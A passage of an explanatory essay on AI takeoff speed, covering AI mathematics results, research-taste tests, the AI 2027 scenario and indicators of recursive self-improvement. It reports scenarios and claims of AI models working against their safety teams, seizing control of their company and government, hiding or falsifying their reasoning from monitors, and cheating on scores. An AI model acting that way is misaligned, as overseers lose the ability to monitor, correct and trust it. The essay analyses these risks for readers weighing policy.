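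METR's estimate came from outsiders whom Anthropic did not pay, so commercial interest is a weaker reason to discount it than to discount the numbers Anthropic chose to publish. The more serious weakness is that the strongest evidence is still secret. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic and METR judge whether it supports a doubling.

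## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to research judgement

METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace covers only well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Research also takes judgement about which ideas to test, and whether a promising result from a small model justifies a months-long training run. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these two kinds of work. People who expect a fast takeoff answer that the gap will close, or that AI can make a lot of progress even if it doesn't.

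### The surge in mathematics

Mathematics is the obvious place to look for evidence, because mathematicians can check a proof and AI has advanced extremely fast there. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases.

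Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI paid about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. At that price, the model didn't need to predict which problems it could solve.

Specialists were impressed by some of the individual proofs as well as by how many there were. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer notes that two of OpenAI's solutions use a favourite technique of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He says the two problems "could not be farther apart".

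By December, many of the best-known open problems in mathematics had been solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

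Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single object, made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure of 21% for OpenAI's October release. These figures don't support the view, previously held by many people, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

Announced successes can still make AI look more dependable than it is, since companies often don't disclose how many attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the others solved none. They picked the problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and newer models have come out since. But a system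 that solves a small share of problems is much more useful to someone who can choose among thousands than to someone who needs one particular answer.

An AI company is closer to the first position, because it mostly doesn't care which improvement to its training methods it finds next, as long as it finds one.

### Patel's argument

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) treats mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months.

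His main evidence is the order in which AI's abilities arrived. AI took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. It did this before anyone had shown that it could ask deep questions or open up new fields.

Patel expects AI research to be more vulnerable to automation than mathematics because the two fields want different things. Mathematicians want to understand things, so settling a long list of conjectures matters to them mainly if it leads to new concepts. AI companies want a training recipe that works, and they can use it without knowing why. Deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. So the patient, repetitive work that produced hundreds of theorems would be worth far more to an AI company than to mathematics.

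He illustrates this with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Patel got the example from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Its main component, attention, lets a model draw directly on distant parts of a text. Many researchers had already noticed that attention carried information across long sequences and made training easier to run in parallel. On this account, inventing the transformer mostly required combining known pieces and testing the result.

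Testing the transformer took little compute. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reported that its larger translation model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, so a persistent researcher could have tried many wrong versions first. The example is weaker evidence that the idea was easy to find. Anyone who knows the answer can pick attention out of the hundreds of techniques researchers were discussing in 2015, most of which led nowhere. A better test would give an AI only the literature up to 2015 and count how many bad designs it tried before it reached a transformer.

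### Who thinks of the question

Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* argued in August that proving theorems is only one part of mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of symbolic algebra after that, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord thinks that if machines take over proof too, mathematicians could move on again, to choosing questions and inventing new fields.

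Choosing research questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. More statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. If a machine could prove any true statement in a microsecond and worked through all possible statements, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering almost none of the others. Ord saw very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, and pointed out that nobody has a good benchmark for it or a good reward for training it.

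He also measures how much of the work can go into forming a question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in its answer except one bit, the "yes" or "no" itself. In OpenAI's October release, the model received its 4,000 problems ready-made, so it didn't have to form them.

Patel quotes Ord's essay and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI needs deep judgement before it can do anything important, but it doesn't fully answer Ord, because a Millennium Prize problem is a question someone has already posed. An AI company can set a goal, such as making training more efficient, but somebody still has to think of a change that might achieve it.

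How hard that is depends on whether improvements work separately. Suppose a training recipe involves thirty yes-or-no choices:

- If each choice helps or hurts on its own, thirty experiments are enough to settle them all, and no taste is needed.
- If the recipe works only when all thirty choices are right, there are about a billion combinations, and blind testing is hopeless.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these. In AI research, a slightly better recipe usually gets a slightly better score, whereas a proof checker gives no credit for an argument that almost works. This advantage strengthens Patel's case as it applies to the many small improvements that make up ordinary progress. It helps less with a new approach that performs worse than the old one until several parts are in place.

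Ord's historical example could support either man's view. He says that the main ideas behind curved and higher-dimensional geometry could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took two thousand years to find them. This may mean that such ideas are very hard to find even when people already know enough to understand them. It could also mean that many remain for a tireless searcher to find, as Patel believes.

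### Whether AI research keeps score

Later in November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addressed an objection from Cindy Wu on X. Wu wrote that a system can only improve on a metric after someone has defined it, and that turning vague aims into measures an AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. She also thought Patel had skipped the problem of data by assuming AI would automate it.

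Patel answered that AI research already has good measures. In pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, researchers check how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. He also suggested testing how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI trained only on pre-1700 writing could work out general relativity.

These measures differ a lot in how useful they would be to an automated researcher. Prediction error responds to small improvements within a single run, but a model can predict text better without getting better at managing a long project. Passing the relativity test would be very impressive, but until a model came close, the test would give researchers little idea whether they were making progress.

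His second answer is stronger. Advances in AI tend to spread well beyond the task people first tested them on. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but their design also works well for generating images. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and the models are now useful in many other areas. So an AI that was good only at improving scores in a few areas could still produce successors with much broader abilities.

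Patel gave the same answer to a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what he described. He agreed that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as AI made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects video editing to improve along with everything else.

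Patel cited a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in anything else, so an AI that could replace them could presumably do it too.

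That finding doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that sells practice tasks to AI companies. To teach a model about cross-border company buyouts, for example, a supplier hires someone who does them for a living. The expert designs realistic documents and spreadsheets and writes the criteria for success. AI agents can speed this up, such as by interviewing the expert, but they still need someone who knows what good work looks like. invertedpassion thinks a crude form of self-improvement has already begun and expects that any superintelligence it leads to will be uneven.

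Uneven abilities would not rule out a fast takeoff, because Patel's argument depends on little more than AI being good at AI research. But the unevenness matters if AI is weak at the judgement that research requires.

Even where AI clearly increases the number of discoveries, the additional ones may be less important. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose in 2026, but generally rose less in the more severe categories. Databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known vulnerabilities. An AI company could similarly overestimate its progress if it counted improvements to its training code without considering how much each one mattered.

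### Experiments on research itself

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

This is direct evidence for Patel's view because it compares AI agents with human experts on AI research. But the conditions suited the agents. People had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, and small models take little compute to test. The result also covers only the agents' best methods, so it doesn't show whether they began with better ideas than the researchers or tested more ideas. That may not matter for takeoff speed. If most of what limits AI progress can be turned into problems like these,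 companies could automate a large part of their research without AI having much taste.

In the other experiment, models could not test anything. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had them choose between two proposals for safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and they did no better. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

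With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would reach 60% about 4% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. So it isn't certain that any of the models had real skill at this. The gap between models and people is much clearer, because a model that truly agreed with the experts 77% of the time would almost never score as low as 60%.

The labels are only expert opinions. Experts disagree with each other about research, and nobody has run all the proposals to see which were better. A model with much better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them, but it would be surprising if it agreed with them no more often than chance, because experienced researchers presumably have some skill at judging proposals.

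TASTE also fits badly with the AI Futures Project's November modelling, which had AI's research taste matching a median human researcher's by September. AI may be better at choosing the next training experiment than at judging a written safety proposal, because it gets results back from experiments. Still, it is odd for models to have average taste in one kind of AI research and no detectable taste in another.

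### How far trial and error can go

Poor research judgement matters little if experiments are cheap enough for an AI to try every idea. If one researcher's ideas work one time in twenty and another's work one time in five, the first spends $15,000 more on each success when experiments cost $1,000 each, and a company can run them all at once. When experiments cost $10 million each, the difference is $150 million.

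AI thinking is already cheap enough for companies to buy a lot of it. Patel reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August.

Companies can also use small experiments to decide which full-size ones to run. Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 ideas, ten of which would work on a full-size model. They test all of them on small models, and 109 pass: the ten good ideas and 99 of the 990 bad ones. The company then needs about eleven full-size runs per success, instead of a hundred.

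But repeating the small tests won't help any further if the 99 bad ideas really do work on small models and fail only on large ones. Researchers then need to understand why some results hold at larger scales, or have good intuition for which ones will. With chips for experiments in short supply, weak judgement would waste them on large tests of bad ideas.

Delays cause a similar problem. If a result takes three months to arrive, a company can learn from it and try again only four times a year, however many agents it has. Agents can test many ideas in each round, but they have to wait for the results before building on them. Some questions may take even longer to answer, such as whether a model stays honest after months of work with little supervision.

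Lagging judgement would probably hold back safety research more than capabilities research, because a company can usually tell within days whether a change makes training more efficient but has no comparable test of whether a model much stronger than its overseers would behave well. The ten failures at Anthropic show that AI can help a lot once people know what to measure. TASTE gives little reason yet to trust AI to decide what safety researchers should work on.

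A company could have people make the research choices and let AI do everything else. Amdahl's law would then limit the speed of takeoff. If choosing is a tenth of what researchers used to do, researcher uplift cannot exceed tenfold, which by Greenblatt's formula limits overall acceleration to about 2.7 times. If choosing is only a fiftieth of the work, the limits are fiftyfold uplift and an acceleration of about six times.

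If the step from human-level researchers to superintelligence would take ten years at the old pace of progress, it would take nearly four years in the first case and about 20 months in the second, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Twenty months would give governments very little time to respond, though neither case is a fast takeoff in the sense of months or less.

Companies might not accept those limits. Like the overloaded reviewers in He and colleagues' study, an AI company in a close race could stop checking carefully and let its models choose the experiments before they could do it well. This would waste more computing power but could still be faster than waiting for people, as long as most mistakes were minor and showed up quickly.

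## What a faster-than-expected transition would look like

A company could automate most of its research before people outside noticed much. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how that might happen, following an invented American company called OpenBrain month by month. In their latest grading of the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress has run at about three quarters of the scenario's pace, so its order of events is more useful here than its dates. AI first does most of OpenBrain's coding, then most of its research. It then surpasses experts in every field, and the physical economy changes last.

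People who expect a gradual takeoff mostly agree about the coding. But they think the supply of chips will then limit research, and that making more chips will require factories and paying customers. So they think the physical economy must start changing long before AI surpasses every expert.

### Research speed in *AI 2027*

The scenario measures research speed with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI. Its supply of chips still grows at the normal rate, and chips account for about half of normal progress, so overall progress speeds up by much less than a factor of 10.

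| Month in 2027 | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Engineering nearly as good as the top experts' | 3 | 2 |
| March | Superhuman coding | 4 | 2.5 |
| June | Most of the research | 10 | 5.5 |
| August | The job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | 13 |
| September | AI research better than any person's | 50 | 25.5 |

The last column is the average of the multiplier and 1, because half of progress doesn't speed up. By the same conversion, METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic corresponds to a multiplier of 3 if AI caused the whole speed-up. OpenBrain reaches that multiplier in January 2027.

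In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained how multipliers like these could lead to superintelligence in about a year. They first guessed how long each step would take human researchers with no AI help and no extra computing power. Their median guess was that getting from AI that matches the best human researcher to AI that is vastly better would take people 19 years. But the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 along the way, so their median dates for the two milestones are four months apart. The next step, to AI that is vastly better than people at every intellectual task, would take people 95 years, but about five months with AI doing the research.

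These guesses are extremely uncertain. The 80% range for the 19-year step ran from 2.3 to 380 years. Even if superhuman coding arrived in March 2027, the forecast range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

### When AI does most of the coding

In January, each OpenBrain researcher in effect manages a team of AI workers. By March, the company runs 200,000 copies of a new model, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that making coding about a hundred times as fast would make research only about five times as fast, because research would still have to wait for experiments.

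In the AI 2027 scenario, government officials are most interested in AI's ability to hack. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expects people to be scared by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, partly because AI is improving so quickly at coding. OpenBrain shows its model to the American government in February, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. OpenBrain doesn't release the model to the public. It says the model is too dangerous, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research.

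Even the gradual view of this stage involves dramatic change. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. He thinks this explains why so many researchers at AI companies expect AI to outdo them at their jobs. But he doubts that making experiments easier will change the nature of the models very much. On this view, good ideas would become more valuable than skilled programming for staff at these companies, and everyone else would see products improve steadily.

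### When AI does most of the research

By June, most people at OpenBrain can't contribute anything useful, and some slow their AI teams down by micromanaging them. The best researchers still help with planning and with choosing what to study, but when they suggest an idea, they often hear that the AI tested it three weeks ago and it didn't work. They wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. They work longer and longer hours, knowing their work will matter for only a few more months.

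The president's advisers have seen an early version of the new model, but most officials, academics and journalists still underestimate how fast things are moving. Britain knows even less. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the British government's AI safety institute before deploying them, but the agreement covered only deployment outside the company.

In July, OpenBrain releases a smaller, cheaper model that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, while sceptics keep listing things the model can't do. The White House doesn't grasp the situation until August, because a two- or threefold speed-up in AI research had been easy to dismiss as like having good personal assistants. Officials now draw up plans to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres if America's lead is in danger, and diplomats consider what an arms-control treaty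 for AI might look like.

On the gradual path, OpenBrain would run short of chips for experiments at about this point. Additional AI researchers would mostly wait for chips, and managers would spend much of their time deciding whose experiments to run first. To go much faster, the company would need more data centres, which require electricity, building permits and money from customers. Governments would see the takeoff coming from planning applications, and the public would see it from construction sites and power bills. But today's data centre construction doesn't show which path the world is on, because companies would be building on either one.

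### When AI surpasses experts in every field

In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. Its staff can barely follow the work, and they relate to the AI as a board of directors does to a company.

The safety team then finds signs that the model is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Somebody leaks the team's memo in October, and the public learns for the first time that the model exists. Congress issues subpoenas, allies discover that they had seen only obsolete models, and the government takes on part of the company's management. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it keeps racing.

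Christiano described a broadly similar course of events in November 2026, beginning with AI companies automating more and more of their own research. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes longer extracts in which he says this would rapidly increase the quantity and quality of research labour. He told Patel that if a fast intelligence explosion follows, the company will quite likely lose control of its AI at some point during it.

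*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario for what could happen next, in which AI agents gain effective control of the company that built them, spread far beyond it and eventually overthrow the American government. Christiano says this could plausibly happen in 6 to 12 months, and he puts the risk within a year at roughly 10%.

In *AI 2027*, people at least get a warning and a chance to make a decision. Christiano is less hopeful, because he thinks companies' methods of assessing risk are probably not good enough to show when things are starting to go wrong. A company that did notice might still be afraid to stop, because someone could steal its model and carry on.

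Christiano also thinks that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it, but Narayanan expects AI companies to need experience from real customers. If Narayanan is right, AI would become dangerous more slowly, and many people outside the companies would see it happening.

Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have given much the same account in 2016. The new evidence from 2026 is mostly about speed, and it gives much less reason to change one's mind about whether companies would lose control.

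In a gradual transition, AI surpasses experts in one field at a time. It might surpass the best tax lawyers years before it surpasses the best surgeons, so each profession and its regulators would have time to respond.

### When the physical economy changes

In a faster-than-expected transition, factories and laboratories would change last. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that AI's intellectual abilities would rise quickly but smoothly before then, so the change would seem sudden mainly to people outside the AI companies.

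In the better ending of *AI 2027*, the government and OpenBrain's leaders keep control of a superintelligence and release it to the public, and the economy grows rapidly. According to Astral Codex Ten, people begin to settle space around 2030, but fewer than a hundred technology executives and government officials hold most of the power. Most citizens would get extraordinary new products with little say in the decisions behind them.

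On the gradual path, the physical economy would change throughout, because AI would need factories and power stations in order to improve. Workers would see robots arrive in one industry after another, and governments would have growth and employment figures to act on.

### Counting progress in old-pace years

An old-pace year is the amount of AI progress that used to take one year. If progress stays at twice the old pace, each calendar year brings two old-pace years of progress. If the pace starts at twice the old rate and then doubles every six months, after *t* years it is 2 × 4^*t* times the old rate, and total progress is 2 × (4^*t* − 1) / ln 4 old-pace years.

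| Time elapsed | Total at a steady doubled pace | Total if the pace keeps doubling | Pace by then, if it keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4.3 | 8 |
| 18 months | 3 | 10.1 | 16 |
| 2 years | 4 | 21.6 | 32 |

This arithmetic is not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the pace will double again, and a chip shortage could stop the doubling at any point in the table. In *AI 2027*, which is much more extreme, OpenBrain's overall pace doubles roughly every two months between January and September.

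After three months, the faster path is ahead by about five weeks of progress at the old rate, a gap that one unusually good model could easily explain. After two years, it is ahead by more than 17 years of progress at the old rate, and over half of its progress has come in the last six months.

### Why outsiders could miss it

Outsiders mostly judge AI by the models they can use. Suppose a company always releases a model six months after its own staff start using it. At the old pace of progress, the public is six months behind. If the pace doubles and then holds steady, the same delay leaves the public behind by a year of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles and then keeps doubling every six months, that gap reaches 11.5 years by the end of the second year.

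Companies may also delay releases longer or stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

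Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees probably have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so it is hard to tell how common these views are. But unreleased models produced many of the recent breakthroughs in mathematics, which is public evidence that the internal models are very strong. According to Mills, the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

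Even the companies' own staff may not see everything. Researchers have relied on reading models' step-by-step reasoning to catch a model that is planning to break a rule. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version of it.

Economic statistics would be little help on the fast path. An AI that works only on its company's research adds nothing to sales. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Companies might be keeping more of their best AI for themselves, or the faster progress might have less practical value than METR's estimate suggests. Official figures also arrive late. Statistical agencies usually publish output figures weeks after a quarter ends, and by the end of the second year in the table, a single quarter contains nearly seven years of progress at the old pace.

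Benchmarks would also stop being useful sooner. Suppose that at the old pace, a test is useful for three years, from the first models that can answer some of its questions to the first that can answer nearly all of them. On the accelerating path, it would last less than four months at the start of the second year and about one month at the end of that year. Once models reach the top score, the results stop rising, so an outsider who relied on old tests might think progress had slowed when it was speeding up.

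### Why there may be no starting date

Mowshowitz points out that recursive self-improvement need not have an exact starting time. He still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, when people are less and less involved and faster progress leads to still faster progress.

The accelerating path in the table speeds up without a sudden break that would mark the start of a takeoff. If a takeoff starts when progress reaches three times the old pace, it would begin in the fourth month. If the threshold is ten times, it would begin ten months later. Between those dates, people using the two thresholds would disagree about whether a takeoff had begun, even if they agreed on every measurement.

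It is also unclear when AI has taken over research. In June, OpenBrain's AI does most of the research, but the work would still go half as fast without the people. A chief executive could truthfully tell Congress that human researchers remained essential while an employee truthfully said that AI did most of the work.

Mowshowitz says people's ability to change course could also disappear gradually. Waiting for an obvious event before acting is therefore risky, because the last good opportunity to act may pass months before everyone agrees that AI is in charge.

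### What people could do with less time

Fast progress makes it harder to test each model before its successor arrives. While a safety team spends six months studying a model, a company moving at a steady doubled pace makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. On the accelerating path, the company makes almost six years' worth of progress at the old pace during a six-month study that begins after the first year. AI can do much of the testing, but people then have to decide whether to trust it. At OpenBrain, people need several days to check what one of the models does in a day.

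Christiano thinks better grading of models' work, and fixes for models that cheat to get high scores, will help for the next few generations. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The companies mostly hope that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Cotra and Wiblin discussed that plan in October 2025 and thought the competitive pressure during the explosion could be irresistible. A company would have to move much of its AI labour from making models more capable to making them safe, just when its rivals had the most to gain by not doing so.

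Improving security also takes time. Constantin reports Christiano's view that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their algorithmic work. He thinks fixing this would take months, possibly 6 to 12, and wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they finish. On the accelerating path, a year-long security upgrade would coincide with 4.3 years of progress at the old pace if it began now, and 17.3 years if it began a year later. The company would be trying to protect far more valuable models with defences it designed for much weaker ones.

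In the 18 months it takes to write, pass and enforce a law, AI would make about ten years of progress at the old pace if it kept accelerating, or three years' worth if the pace doubled and then held steady. Legislators would have to write the law for systems that nobody had seen. They would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, which Britain's agreement with OpenBrain failed to do.

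Governments can do some of this work in advance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes advice from the research organisation RAND that the United States keep its options open because so much about takeoff is unknown. Among other steps, RAND suggests finding out what the most advanced AI systems can do, at home and abroad, and preparing emergency plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which problems people can leave until they have a superintelligence to help. Some problems will arise before then, and the chance to act on others will have passed.

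People who expect a gradual transition argue that there will be more time and much better information. A law written now could easily regulate the wrong thing, whereas regulators who had watched AI change several industries would know what to look for. In a conversation with Patel, Erdil told Kokotajlo that it was too early to pause. One argument in that conversation was that if companies paused now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake.

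They also discussed whether misaligned AI would slow recursive self-improvement. A company can't safely hand its research to agents that cheat or conceal what they are doing, so it would have to spend time checking them. Anthropic has already delayed training one recent model to improve security, and OpenAI has said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. But this only slows a takeoff if companies notice the problem and are willing to wait. OpenBrain's leaders have evidence against their model in September and hesitate because a competitor is two months behind. Slower releases also don't necessarily slow research, since a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell.

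Some measures would be worth having whether takeoff is fast or slow, such as better security and rules that let governments see what companies' internal models can do. Measures that are costly to sustain are harder to plan for. A company might be able to put most of its AI labour into safety for six months, but it would struggle to do so for ten years while its competitors sold better products.

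## Measurements that would tell a fast takeoff from a gradual one

Anyone choosing between these measures would want to know early whether the takeoff is fast or gradual, but the most familiar statistics, such as world output and company revenue, would be among the last to show it.

The table ranks nine indicators by how early they would probably move in a fast takeoff, starting with the earliest.

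| Indicator | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is gradual | Latest reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | Approaches 100% while progress keeps speeding up | Stalls, or approaches 100% while progress levels off | 26% at Anthropic in September, up from under 1% | The company decides what counts as leading |
| Algorithmic gains at fixed computing power | Each doubling of efficiency takes less time | Doublings take as long as before, or longer | Public estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | Companies keep the best data secret |
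| Slope of capabilities indices | Keeps getting steeper | Settles at a steady rate after each jump | 1.9 times the earlier slope at Anthropic, 1.4 with other developers included | Models are near the top score on many of the tests |
| Time horizons | Doubling time keeps shrinking | Doubling time stays the same or grows | Doubling about every four months | Mostly well-specified tasks |
| Lag between internal and public models | Grows quickly, measured in capability | Stays fairly small | No regular figures | Companies choose what to disclose |
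| Chip and power supply | Changes little during takeoff, while chip rents jump | Multiplies for years before AI surpasses all experts | Computing capacity growing 3.3-fold a year; rents for an older chip up 50% from December to July | Companies build data centres in both cases |
| AI revenue | Falls far behind capabilities | Reaches trillions of dollars first | Heading for just over $200 billion a year at OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Counts what customers spend, not what they gain |
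| Progress in physical technology | Stays near the old pace, then surges | Rises along with AI | Nobody publishes a figure | Hard to average across fields |
| World output | Grows almost normally until very late | Doubles over four years before it doubles in one | About 3% growth a year | Also depends on regulation and adoption |

The index figures come from METR, and the chip rents and revenue come from Wiblin in July. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has observed a takeoff.

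Chips, electricity and revenue would rise much earlier in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one. But all three are already growing very fast, which could happen in either case, so their growth alone is a poor way to tell the two apart.

### Counting what AI agents do

The share of research that AI leads would change first, because a company has to hand work to AI before AI can speed it up. But such measures are easy to misread. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

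OpenAI's research staff were by then running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity suggested.

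A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), tracks more, including how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how OpenAI's models score on its own capabilities index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. If research has to wait for the tasks that agents fail, the average success rate overstates how close AI is to replacing researchers.

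*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes that companies track more than a dozen measures together, because no single number follows automation closely. Benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and are weak evidence of whether AI helps in a real company. The proposed measures include researcher headcount, how staff spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff.

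Some of these measurements would be easy to collect but can be misleading. Wages fell as a share of AI companies' spending between 2014 and 2024, when AI did hardly any of the research, so a rising capital share need not mean automation. Data on how companies divide their computing power would be more useful, because it would show whether extra chips for experiments explain a speed-up. Anthropic cancelled a similar check during METR's investigation.

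Chan, Padarath and colleagues also discuss the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. If AI makes more of the high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is much more worrying than either change alone. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. This would address a company's objection that the figures help its rivals, though it could hide one company pulling ahead.

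Measuring how much AI speeds up people's work is getting harder because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so timing each task no longer shows how much time they save. METR has been exploring automated analysis of agents' transcripts as an alternative.

### Better algorithms, or better use of them

Algorithmic gains at fixed computing power would be the most direct evidence of a software loop. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of these gains. Outsiders have partial substitutes, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. However, perplexity also improves when a company trains with more computing power.

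OpenAI's perplexity figures have recently broken with their earlier trend, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar METR index have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR published on 5 December to explain the gap. It proposes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, so a model that predicts text much better may still benefit little from thinking at length. If this is right, pre-training could be accelerating without a matching rise in what the models can do, and a forecaster could reach opposite conclusions from two reasonable measures.

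### Tests that models outgrow

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evaluations of public models and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure. The best models had reached the top of METR's earlier set of tasks by the summer, so METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

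Progress remained exponential on some of these abilities, but results were weaker where the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

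But there are signs of improvement here too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago models were clearly below it. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. Two verbal grades a year apart can't give a growth rate, so the data are worst for the ability that matters most to the argument about research judgement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

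Measuring the other abilities as they improve is expensive. If time horizons double every four months, METR's tasks need to become eight times as long every year. After a year, a test made of week-long tasks would have to be replaced by one made of two-month tasks, and someone would have to pay skilled people to attempt them.
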